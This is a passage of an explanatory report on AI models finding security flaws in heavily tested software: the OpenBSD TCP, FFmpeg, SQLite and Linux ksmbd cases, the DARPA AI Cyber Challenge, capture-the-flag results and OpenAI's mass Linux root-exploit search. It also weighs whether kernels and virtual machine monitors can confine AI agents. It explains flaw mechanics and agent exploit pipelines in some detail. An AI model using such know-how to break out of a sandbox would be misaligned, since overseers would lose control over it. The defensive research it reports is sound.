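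Logic errors are harder to find for a different reason. A program that gives a user access to the wrong file may run normally, so a crash oracle misses the error. Testers can find these errors if they have another way to recognise a wrong result. Manuel Rigger, for example, built fuzzers that found many cases in which SQLite returned incorrect answers. But someone has to define what counts as wrong, and this is often difficult for security rules.

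### How far the precedent applies to AI

The history of fuzzing supports the worry about security records, because a new method found serious flaws in software that had passed years of careful testing, and little in the software's earlier record pointed to them. This history also supports the hope that such records can recover. SQLite's developers adopted the new tools, fixed the flaws they found, and made the program much harder to attack with the same tools.

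Carlini and colleagues use this precedent to predict that, after a difficult transition, AI will help defenders more than attackers. They note that people once feared large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster. It did, but fuzzers are now an important part of how defenders secure software. In the long run, they expect that defenders will be able to use language models to fix bugs before releasing new code.

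The comparison is strongest where defenders have the time and money to act on what they find. SQLite is a small program with very responsive developers, but Linux is far larger, and its developers can't respond to every report that way. In *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (2026), a discussion on a kernel mailing list, one participant wrote that zero syzbot reports was "not a goal I can get behind" and refused to spend personal time on it. Tan (2026), in *VEGA*, reported that an AI-based auditing tool had found hundreds of valid Linux bugs in about five months, despite years of earlier fuzzing.

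AI could also make fuzzing more effective. Fuzzers miss many bugs because there aren't enough people to write harnesses, and models can write them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers at the security company Trail of Bits using a model to build a fuzzing setup with dozens of entry points in less than a day, which they estimated would have taken at least several weeks by hand. Both attackers and defenders can benefit, but defenders can keep using the harnesses in their regular testing.

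Two differences between fuzzers and AI models make the precedent less reassuring. A fuzzer produces an input that makes a program fail, and a person then has to work out whether it is useful for an attack. AI models can also write exploits, so attackers may need much less time and skill to use the bugs that models find. Models can find logic errors too, but there is no crash to confirm them, so defenders have more checking to do. OpenAI reports that its models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits' engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a project.

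The other difference is that AI models improve within months, while the basic method of AFL has stayed much the same since 2014, which gave developers years to fix what it could find. A program that has survived a search by one AI model may have many flaws that the next can find. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that every advance exposes flaws that were previously too hard to discover. AISLE sells AI security tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but SQLite's experience with successive fuzzers fits it.

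Carlini and colleagues may be right about software in general in the long run, but an operator confining an agent today needs to know whether a particular kernel or virtual machine monitor can withstand that agent. The history of fuzzing suggests that the best evidence would come from searching that software for vulnerabilities with a model at least as capable as the agent, then allowing enough time to fix what it finds. If a stronger model arrives before the fixes do, the operator will have to rely on software that has not yet been shown to withstand it.

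## How a language-model agent finds flaws in old, heavily tested code

A language model searches for flaws much as a human auditor does. It reads the source code, guesses where the programmer went wrong, and runs the program to check. It differs mostly in scale. Carlini and colleagues ran their model on OpenBSD about a thousand times with the same short instruction, and few projects could afford a thousand human audits.

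### The search procedure

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection. They start Claude Code there with a one-paragraph instruction that amounts to "find a security vulnerability in this program". The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, along with an input that demonstrates the flaw and steps to reproduce it.

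To cover a whole project, the model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A list of constants gets a 1, and code that processes raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. Agents then work down the ranking, each searching a different file so that hundreds of them don't all report the same flaw. Another agent then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. Human experts check the reports of the most severe flaws before anyone sends them to the maintainers.

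Every step can miss real flaws. The agent can test only the version that the researchers built, with the features they switched on. Ranking the files saves money, but the ranking is a guess, and agents may never search a low-ranked file that contains a flaw. Carlini and colleagues think that one advantage of AI searches is that they reach code people would skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". A ranking that relied on the same assumption would lose this advantage. An agent that is given one file can also miss flaws that arise only from how several files work together. It can open the other files, but it first has to suspect a connection.

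The agent's reading and guessing also depend partly on luck, so two runs on the same code can reach opposite conclusions. Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on software like that in their training data, such as the Linux kernel and the major browsers, and worse on industrial control systems or medical devices. If they are right, the kernels that confine AI agents are among the programs that models are best at searching for flaws.

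The crash oracle makes the results trustworthy. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports of memory errors in Firefox, found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one was real. But a crash oracle confirms a flaw only if the agent triggers it, and it misses logic errors. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* gives results for one kind of logic error, in which a program fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, cautions that it graded Mythos by a different method from the others and that Mythos was also looking for many other kinds of flaw.

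The agent that filters the reports runs on the same model as the agent that wrote them, so it may repeat that agent's mistakes or reject a real flaw. Human review is more reliable but slow. Contractors had checked 198 reports by April 2026 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. That is good evidence about the ratings, but it does not measure how many real flaws the earlier steps discarded.

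### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, had an easier task than Mythos Preview. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, one at a time, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. Google Project Zero (2024) explained that this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a past bug gives the agent a definite theory to start from.

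The agent found that SQLite mishandled a special value. SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 to mean a row's built-in identifier, which is not an ordinary column. One function did not allow for the −1, so it used the number to calculate a position in a small array and wrote to memory just before the array began. The team thought this was probably exploitable.

Reading the code brought the agent close to the bug, but it found the bug only by running the program. It first suspected a different part of the code and tried to adapt one of SQLite's own tests, which failed because the researchers' build lacked an extension the test needed. It then looked for a built-in feature that would reach the same code, wrote a query using it, and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it had in mind. It explained the cause accurately only after the crash.

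OSS-Fuzz had missed the flaw because its harness did not include the affected extension. Another harness contained an older version of the function, without the flaw. Google's team then ran AFL on the right program for 150 hours of processor time, after checking that the seeds included the necessary keywords, and still did not find it. Even so, the researchers thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The flaw was also new, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well SQLite's older code had been searched.

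A second SQLite flaw, found in 2025, has more bearing on the program's security record. According to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers knew about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it before they could use it, using information from Google's threat intelligence group. SQLite's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), says that an attacker who could run their own database commands might make the program read past the end of an array. If Google's account is right, somebody had found a critical flaw in SQLite and kept it secret, despite the developers' constant fuzzing.

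This case is weaker evidence of what the agent can do. Google refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details, so outsiders don't know how much Big Sleep was told. A flaw is much easier to find after a tip about which part of the program attackers are interested in.

### One hundred runs on a Linux file server

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, published his hits, misses and false alarms, which Google had not done. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes his test of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a file-sharing server that runs inside the Linux kernel. He had already found a flaw there by hand and wanted to know whether the model would find it too. The model had no tools and could not run anything. It received about 3,300 lines of code, a description of the server, and an instruction to look for places where the program uses memory after releasing it.

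o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counted 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false alarms. The three counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Even a success rate of 8 percent is useful, because 28 runs, if independent, give a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also produce about eight false alarms that somebody has to read. When Heelan gave o3 a larger part of the server, about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only one run of 100. At that rate, a 90 percent chance would take about 230 runs, each on a longer and more expensive input. This is a good reason to give each agent a small piece of a project.

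One report from the larger test described a flaw Heelan had not known about. The server lets two connections share one user session. If one logs out, the server frees the memory that describes the user, even though the other may still be using it. Finding this flaw requires thinking about what both connections do at the same time, and Heelan believed it was the first publicly discussed flaw of its kind that a language model had found.

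The new report also made him realise that his own proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate. The fix released the memory and then cleared the reference to the user's data, but a second connection could still briefly use the data between those two steps. When he went back to o3's reports on the original flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others.

Heelan estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that a model could produce 99 percent nonsense and still be useful if its output could be checked automatically. He had to check o3's reports himself, while Mythos Preview's agents had a running copy of the program and a crash oracle. This difference probably matters as much as any improvement in the model's ability to read code.

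### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Computers using TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable connections, number the bytes they send so that the receiver can confirm what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option called selective acknowledgement, which lets the receiver also confirm data that arrived after a gap. The sender's kernel keeps a list of the gaps, or holes, and updates it with each new acknowledgement.

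OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check is normally harmless. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20, an acknowledgement of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as one of bytes 1 to 10.

The code that adds a new hole to the end of the list also had a mistake. If the same acknowledgement had just removed the only existing hole, there was nothing to attach the new one to, and the kernel would write to an invalid address and crash. This looked impossible because the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the beginning of the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

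TCP's byte numbers, however, wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. If the hole begins at 12 on the clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 1, half past six counts as before 12, because it is more than halfway round from 12, and also as after 1, because it is less than halfway round from 1. The comparison works for real byte numbers, which are always close together. But OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could supply a number from the far side of the clock and meet both conditions.

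This helps explain why so many readers missed the flaw. They could reasonably dismiss the missing check as harmless and the problem with the list as unreachable. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to connect the two and remember how the comparison behaves at a distance that never occurs in normal traffic. A fuzzer would have needed to produce a connection with exactly one hole, then a starting number in a narrow band about two billion away from the real ones. Heise's article on OpenBSD 7.9 makes a similar point about fuzzing and adds that the crash has probably never happened in practice.

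OpenBSD (2026) issued the patch on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, with a notice that invalid acknowledgement options "could crash the kernel". The project classed the three-line change as a reliability fix. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a firewall or server repeatedly, which is serious for anyone who depends on the machine, but not to take control or read data. This was the most critical flaw that the search found in OpenBSD, which arguably reflects well on the project's developers.

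About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost to compare with that of a human audit is the total for all the runs, plus the wages of the people who checked the results.

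### The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

In FFmpeg, a video library, the "no slice" marker could coincide with a real slice number. This flaw resembles the one Big Sleep found in SQLite. In both programs, the developers used −1 as a special value in a place that otherwise held ordinary numbers.

FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each small block of a video frame belongs to. When it smooths the edge of a block, it checks the table to see whether the neighbouring block is in the same slice. The developers filled the table with −1 to mean "no slice yet", but each entry has only 16 bits, so −1 is stored as 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits and can go higher than that. Once a slice is numbered 65,535, FFmpeg treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour, which causes the faulty write.

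The marker dates from 2003, but it became dangerous only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code, so a reviewer who passed the original version might have been right. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (tosanjay, 2026) describes a check for too many slices that only wrote an error message and let the program continue. Reviewers of later versions could have mistaken this check for a safeguard.

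Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. To trigger it, a fuzzer would have had to produce many thousands of slices, each with a valid header. Someone reading the code doesn't need to build such an input to notice that a 32-bit counter goes into a 16-bit table.

Carlini and colleagues did not consider this FFmpeg flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several other important flaws, three of which the developers had fixed by version 8.1.

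### Whether small models could have found the same flaws

The strongest challenge to Anthropic's account came from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE. Fort took the functions that contained two of Anthropic's showcase flaws and gave them to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, a fairly simple one that let the program copy too much data into a space of fixed size. One recovered the whole explanation of the OpenBSD flaw, and another recovered part of it. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters most, including how it chooses code to examine and checks the results.

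But recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding that function in an operating system. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models could do unaided. His prompts often contained hints. One suggested considering what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw. Some of the recognition was also doubtful. After a critic pointed out the problem, Fort gave the models the corrected FreeBSD function. Of the six models he tested three times, only one called it safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time.

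Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the OpenBSD flaw, with eight runs each. When the models were given the whole file and simply asked to find the vulnerability, none fully explained the flaw in any run. When they were given only the relevant function, they identified two of the three parts of the explanation in most runs, but in nearly all runs they missed the wraparound, which Fort's hint had pointed to.

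Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* later reported a different result with one of the same models. Vidoc's researchers had the model divide the file into sections, then started a separate agent on each one. Each agent could also look at other files. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

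| Test of the OpenBSD flaw | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The whole project | Mythos Preview found it in a search of about 1,000 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No full explanation in 40 runs |
| Semgrep | The relevant function | Full explanation in 4 of 40 runs, one of which then called the code safe |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in sections that the model chose | Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |
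| Fort | The relevant function, with a hint | 1 of 8 models gave the full explanation |

Only Mythos Preview had to choose the right file. Companies that sell security products ran all the other tests, after Anthropic had published the answer. The same caution applies to the FFmpeg flaw. Several teams found it again with their own tools after its disclosure, according to tosanjay. The analysis by tosanjay began with a request to examine this particular decoder for mismatched number sizes and counters without limits.

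Fort later tested a search without hand-picked code, described in *System Over Model*. His scanner skips the ranking step and has a cheap model read every file, one at a time, without being able to run the program. On FreeBSD's kernel, which has about 35,000 files, hundreds of reports remained after the scanner's own filtering. Fort reviewed the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team had yet to decide. Model fees for all his tests, including this scan and one of OpenBSD's kernel, came to less than $100.

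The filtering made a large difference. One small model had called the corrected FreeBSD function vulnerable in all three of Fort's earlier tests. With several rounds of review, it raised no false alarms about the corrected code in three attempts and still found the original flaw in two of three. But the filter also let through mistakes and rejected real bugs, and Fort gives no result for the OpenBSD flaw, on which the models' results had differed most clearly.

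The evidence therefore supports Fort's view of the system's importance and Anthropic's view of how difficult the hardest searches are. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all eight runs with one procedure and succeeded in all three with another, so a flaw's discovery rate depends on the procedure as well as the model. A developer who reports that a program has survived an AI search should state the model, the procedure, and the number of runs.

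Fort's objection should not reassure anyone who relies on an old security record. If cheap models in a well-designed system can find flaws that human auditors and fuzzers missed for decades, many more people can find them than the few with access to Mythos Preview. A record earned before 2024 may also lose value when somebody improves the procedure, even without a new model.

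## What the DARPA challenge and hacking competitions measured

Nobody knows how many flaws OpenBSD or FFmpeg contains, so nobody can say what share an AI search missed. A competition can avoid this problem by planting flaws and counting how many contestants find. The largest competition of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Other contests rank AI systems against people, some on planted flaws and some on real ones.

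### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Contestants had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The targets were real open-source projects, and the systems could use commercial language models. In DARPA's earlier contest for such systems, which ended in 2016, the targets were small programs for an artificial operating system.

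In the August 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 systems searched altered versions of five projects, including SQLite and the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one real flaw in SQLite. Seven teams went on to the final.

The final took place in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it in detail, using the organisers' database and all seven teams' code. Some of these researchers belonged to finalist teams, including the winning one, and others worked for a company that helped run the contest. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

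The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 projects from OSS-Fuzz. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. They also supplied the fuzzing harnesses, so the systems did not have to work out where to send their inputs. About half the flaws could be anywhere in a project, and a system had 12 hours to search it. The others were in a marked set of recent changes, between 163 and 1,407 lines long, and a system had six hours to search that.

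A proof, meaning an input that made the program fail, earned up to two points, and a correct patch up to six. Teams could also earn a point for judging whether a warning from another tool was right, and up to seven for grouping everything that concerned the same flaw. Wrong groupings lost points. Most awards shrank with time, to half their value at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by

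1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost 6 percent. No points were available for exploits, so the contest did not measure whether the systems could use the flaws they found.

### The results and their two denominators

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The organisers first counted 70 planted flaws, so *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award ceremony slides by programme manager Carney, gave the success rate for finding flaws as 77 percent. The organisers later corrected the count to 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the rate as 86 percent.

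| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The 68 percent is the share of all planted flaws that the teams patched, although one sentence in DARPA's article describes it as a share of the flaws they had identified. The teams patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found.

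The rise from 37 to 86 percent partly reflects better systems, but the task also changed. In the final, teams managed their own cloud computing and had many more projects to search. The final also dropped the Linux kernel, so the challenge offers little direct evidence about the software that matters most for sandboxes.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per successful task. Carney counts any proof, patch, assessment or grouping as a success and puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. That far exceeds the number of flaws, so the count probably includes repeated proofs of the same ones. Dividing the spending by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, which overstates the cost of a single search because seven teams searched the same code. The winning team spent about $2,400 for each flaw it found, including patching. None of these figures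 includes the two years of work building the systems.

By DARPA's first count, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. They produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java. No team patched any of the C zero-days, although systemd's maintainers had independently found and fixed theirs. Six cases are too few to show that AI systems can't repair C, and the same teams patched many planted flaws in it. But most kernels and many virtual machine monitors are written in C, so the result doesn't support the hope that automatic repair will keep up with discovery in such software.

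Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Most of the flaws in Java code made a program run out of memory or stack space. Only two of the ten flaws in C code were buffer overflows, in the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Four were arithmetic overflows, and the others were mostly crashes. The systems found new bugs in software that OSS-Fuzz was already testing, but the list does little to show how many an attacker could have used.

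### Three designs

The winner, Team Atlanta, had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug-finding programs in parallel. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS* that different fuzzers do well on different targets, so the team ran several and let them share useful inputs. Language models wrote new inputs, worked out file formats and sometimes tried to trigger a flaw directly. According to incomplete logs, the part that relied most on language models produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check.

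Trail of Bits, which came second, used language models more sparingly. Its system, Buttercup, ran ordinary fuzzers and had models write extra test inputs for them. Separate agents then found the cause of each failure, planned a fix, wrote it and reviewed failed attempts. The company chose cheaper models because it expected them to be good enough if engineers divided the problem well. Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 flaws and patching 19, for less than 40 percent of what Team Atlanta spent.

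Theori, which placed third, relied mainly on language models and kept fuzzing as a backup. Its system, RoboDuck, collected thousands of possible flaws from models and from Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. About 99.9 percent of Infer's warnings were false, so the system needed a cheap way to filter them. A model first scored each report for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent then examined the most promising fifth for about 50 cents each (Theori, 2025). For 10,000 reports this would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined them all. Other agents tried to write an input that triggered the flaw while still others wrote patches, sometimes for flaws that the system never triggered.

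The table uses Kim and colleagues' figures. It includes the team in sixth place, 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mostly on conventional fuzzing.

| Team | Place | Flaws found | Model costs | Computing costs | Accurate submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 3 | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 44% | 210.7 |
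| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 89% | 105.0 |

The ranking is a poor guide to which team was best at finding flaws. The sixth-placed team found nearly as many as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Theori found more flaws than Trail of Bits and would have come second without the penalty for inaccurate submissions.

### What drove the results

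Zhang and colleagues concluded that reliability explained most of the gap in scores. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring around the time Wireshark appeared, and the researchers think full disks were the most likely cause. Another team's system ran out of memory on its main machine and never recovered. Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout, though it also had failures, including on every challenge from one Java project.

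Team Atlanta wrote that hours before the deadline, it found a line of code that stopped its system from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of all the test projects, and if they had done the same in the final, the system would have patched nothing. The names used in the final did not contain the word.

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on them three times under good laboratory conditions, for up to six hours per harness. Without a language model, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They did much better in C (30 of 40) than in Java (4 of 23), where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The researchers estimated that a system that ran such basic methods reliably and had a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

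The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the language models. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and triggering others required an input that would still be harmful after the program had decompressed or decoded it. A model can read the code and work out what such an input should look like. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in the marked sets of recent changes, which narrowed the search. The models made too many mistakes when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption.

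Patches were harder to judge than proofs. When the researchers gave Claude Code working proofs and asked it to repair the flaws, 53 of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts found 20 of them were wrong. Some only hid the crash, and others broke a feature the tests did not cover. The two leading teams did better, with about 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong.

### Capture-the-flag contests

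In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, organisers hide a secret text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants score by retrieving it. Anthropic entered Claude in several during 2025. In the qualifying round for the contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, Claude competed against some of the world's best teams and solved no challenges. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, with about 180 teams from technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th.

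Claude's result at Airbnb's event shows how much a placing depends on the length of the contest. After an hour, Claude would have looked like one of the best competitors. Skilled people were slower but kept solving harder challenges, and those harder challenges are the better comparison for software that has already survived years of attack.

Other agents have placed higher. One called CAI finished in the top 5 percent of a contest between AI systems and people on the training site Hack The Box, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). In most CTFs nobody defends the target, but agents in the same study attacked and defended at once. Attackers showed no significant advantage when a successful defence also had to keep the service running.

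Contestants in hacking competitions know that there is something to find. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten exercises based on real flaws in company systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did well when given a specific target, and less well when they had to choose where to look.

### RAND's comparison of agents with people

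*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), gave 157 people three multi-step attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, and half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to completion overall.

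In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of security, and otherwise intervened only when a process got stuck.

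This comparison was with novices and technically competent people, so it doesn't show how the agent ranks among expert attackers. In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had made on the same system. Still, the result shows that a poor performance can quickly become outdated. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may soon be too easy to reveal differences between strong models, and they recommend tests with active defenders.

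### Leaderboards and Pwn2Own

In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in their real products. These programmes are often run on HackerOne, a platform that ranks researchers by reputation points. In June 2025 XBOW, an AI system for testing web applications, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Staff at the company behind XBOW checked its reports before submitting them.

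XBOW competed against people who chose their own targets and hours, many of whom were not working full time. Each accepted report earns points, so a system that can test hundreds of websites at once has a large advantage over a person who spends months on one difficult program. XBOW's placing is good evidence that AI can find many real flaws in web applications. It is much weaker evidence of AI's ability to find flaws in a virtual machine monitor, where one exploitable flaw would matter more than a thousand elsewhere.

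Pwn2Own, a contest run by the security company Trend Micro, comes closer to measuring what a sandbox operator needs to know. Contestants prepare for weeks or months, then must use zero-days to take over a fully updated product in front of the judges. Merely crashing the product earns nothing. At the Berlin contest in May 2025, human researchers earned just over $1 million for 28 zero-days. One researcher broke out of VMware ESXi, a widely used virtual machine monitor, which nobody had done at Pwn2Own before.

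ESXi's clean record at Pwn2Own had been weaker evidence of its security than it seemed, even against human attackers. A product can survive the contest because contestants failed to break it, because few of them tried, or because an exploit could sell for more elsewhere. The organizers report successes but cannot count the attempts that researchers gave up on at home.

### From planted flaws to real ones

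Engineers have long used planted flaws to estimate how many real ones a program contains. If a search finds a known share of the planted flaws, they assume that it has found the same share of the real ones:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found

If the systems in the DARPA final found 86 percent of the real flaws, their 25 discoveries would imply a total of about 29. It is hard to believe that only four remained undiscovered in 24 projects, one of which has 4.9 million lines of code. If the systems found only 10 percent of the real flaws, the same 25 discoveries would imply a total of 250.

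The method fails here because the planted flaws were probably much easier to find than the real ones that remained. Ordinary fuzzers found three-quarters of the planted flaws in C within hours, and OSS-Fuzz had already been running on many of these projects for years, so real flaws of that difficulty would mostly have been gone before the contest began. The 86 percent therefore measures how well the systems found flaws of the kind the organisers wrote.

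Each planted flaw also had to be reachable from one of the supplied harnesses, because otherwise no system could have proved it. Real flaws often survive in code that no harness reaches, as those in GStreamer did. The organisers had prepared five challenges without harnesses but left them out of the scoring.

OpenSSL was a harder test because the organisers planted no flaws in its scored challenge. Zhang and colleagues' list of real flaws includes none from OpenSSL. This is slight evidence that OpenSSL is secure, but the search lasted only 12 hours, several systems were unreliable, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

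A contest can show that a system is able to find certain flaws, but a system's failure there is weak evidence that software is safe from it. In April 2025, Claude solved none of the challenges at the DEF CON qualifier. A year later, Carlini and colleagues reported that a newer Claude model had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

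## Mass searches of operating systems and browsers in 2026

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to search the Linux kernel for flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the agents found 948 flaws that would each let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, and that they wrote a working exploit and a patch for every one. The run cost about $1.2 million in model fees.

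Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen exploits of this kind in April. By June another OpenAI model had produced 24, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). Hundreds of flaws from a single search give some idea of how much earlier searchers missed, while one old flaw shows only that they missed something.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

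The agents first picked out the parts of the Linux kernel that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. This narrowed the search from about 40 million lines of code to 2.8 million, or 7 percent, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report on a Russian open-source news site. Agents then read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws.

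Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Where they succeeded, the system tested whether an attacker could use the flaw to read secret data or gain root access, and tried to write the exploit. Agents also drafted the patches. Security researchers review the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before OpenAI sends a report to the kernel's maintainers. The Hacker News quotes these totals:

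| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | |
| Flaws that agents triggered | 1,724 | 75% of possible flaws |
| Exploits that give root access | 948 | 55% of triggered flaws |
| Exploits that leak information | 291 | 17% of triggered flaws |

The agents triggered all 1,724 flaws within 30 hours, about one a minute. The 584 candidates they failed to trigger probably include both mistakes and real flaws that are hard to reach.

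A root exploit is a better check than a crash oracle, which doesn't show whether anyone could use the flaw. A program can check whether an exploit gives the user root access, which removes most of the false reports that Heelan had to read himself. OpenNET reports that OpenAI tested the exploits on ordinary Linux distributions with the usual protections switched on, such as randomising the kernel's location in memory.

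People still work much more slowly than the agents. By early November OpenAI had passed 304 critical findings to the kernel's developers, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA.

The run cost about $1,280 per root exploit, including the agents' failed attempts. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one. The comparison is imperfect because prizes don't measure what an exploit costs to develop, and OpenAI's figure excludes the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. But even if those wages tripled the cost, an exploit would still cost far less than these prizes.

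### How much of the result came from the model

OpenAI at first described the model only as upcoming, then released it on 5 November as GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised for security work and restricted to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 Linux exploits with the same surrounding software. The new model raised that number almost sixfold without a change to the surrounding software, which Fort had argued matters most.

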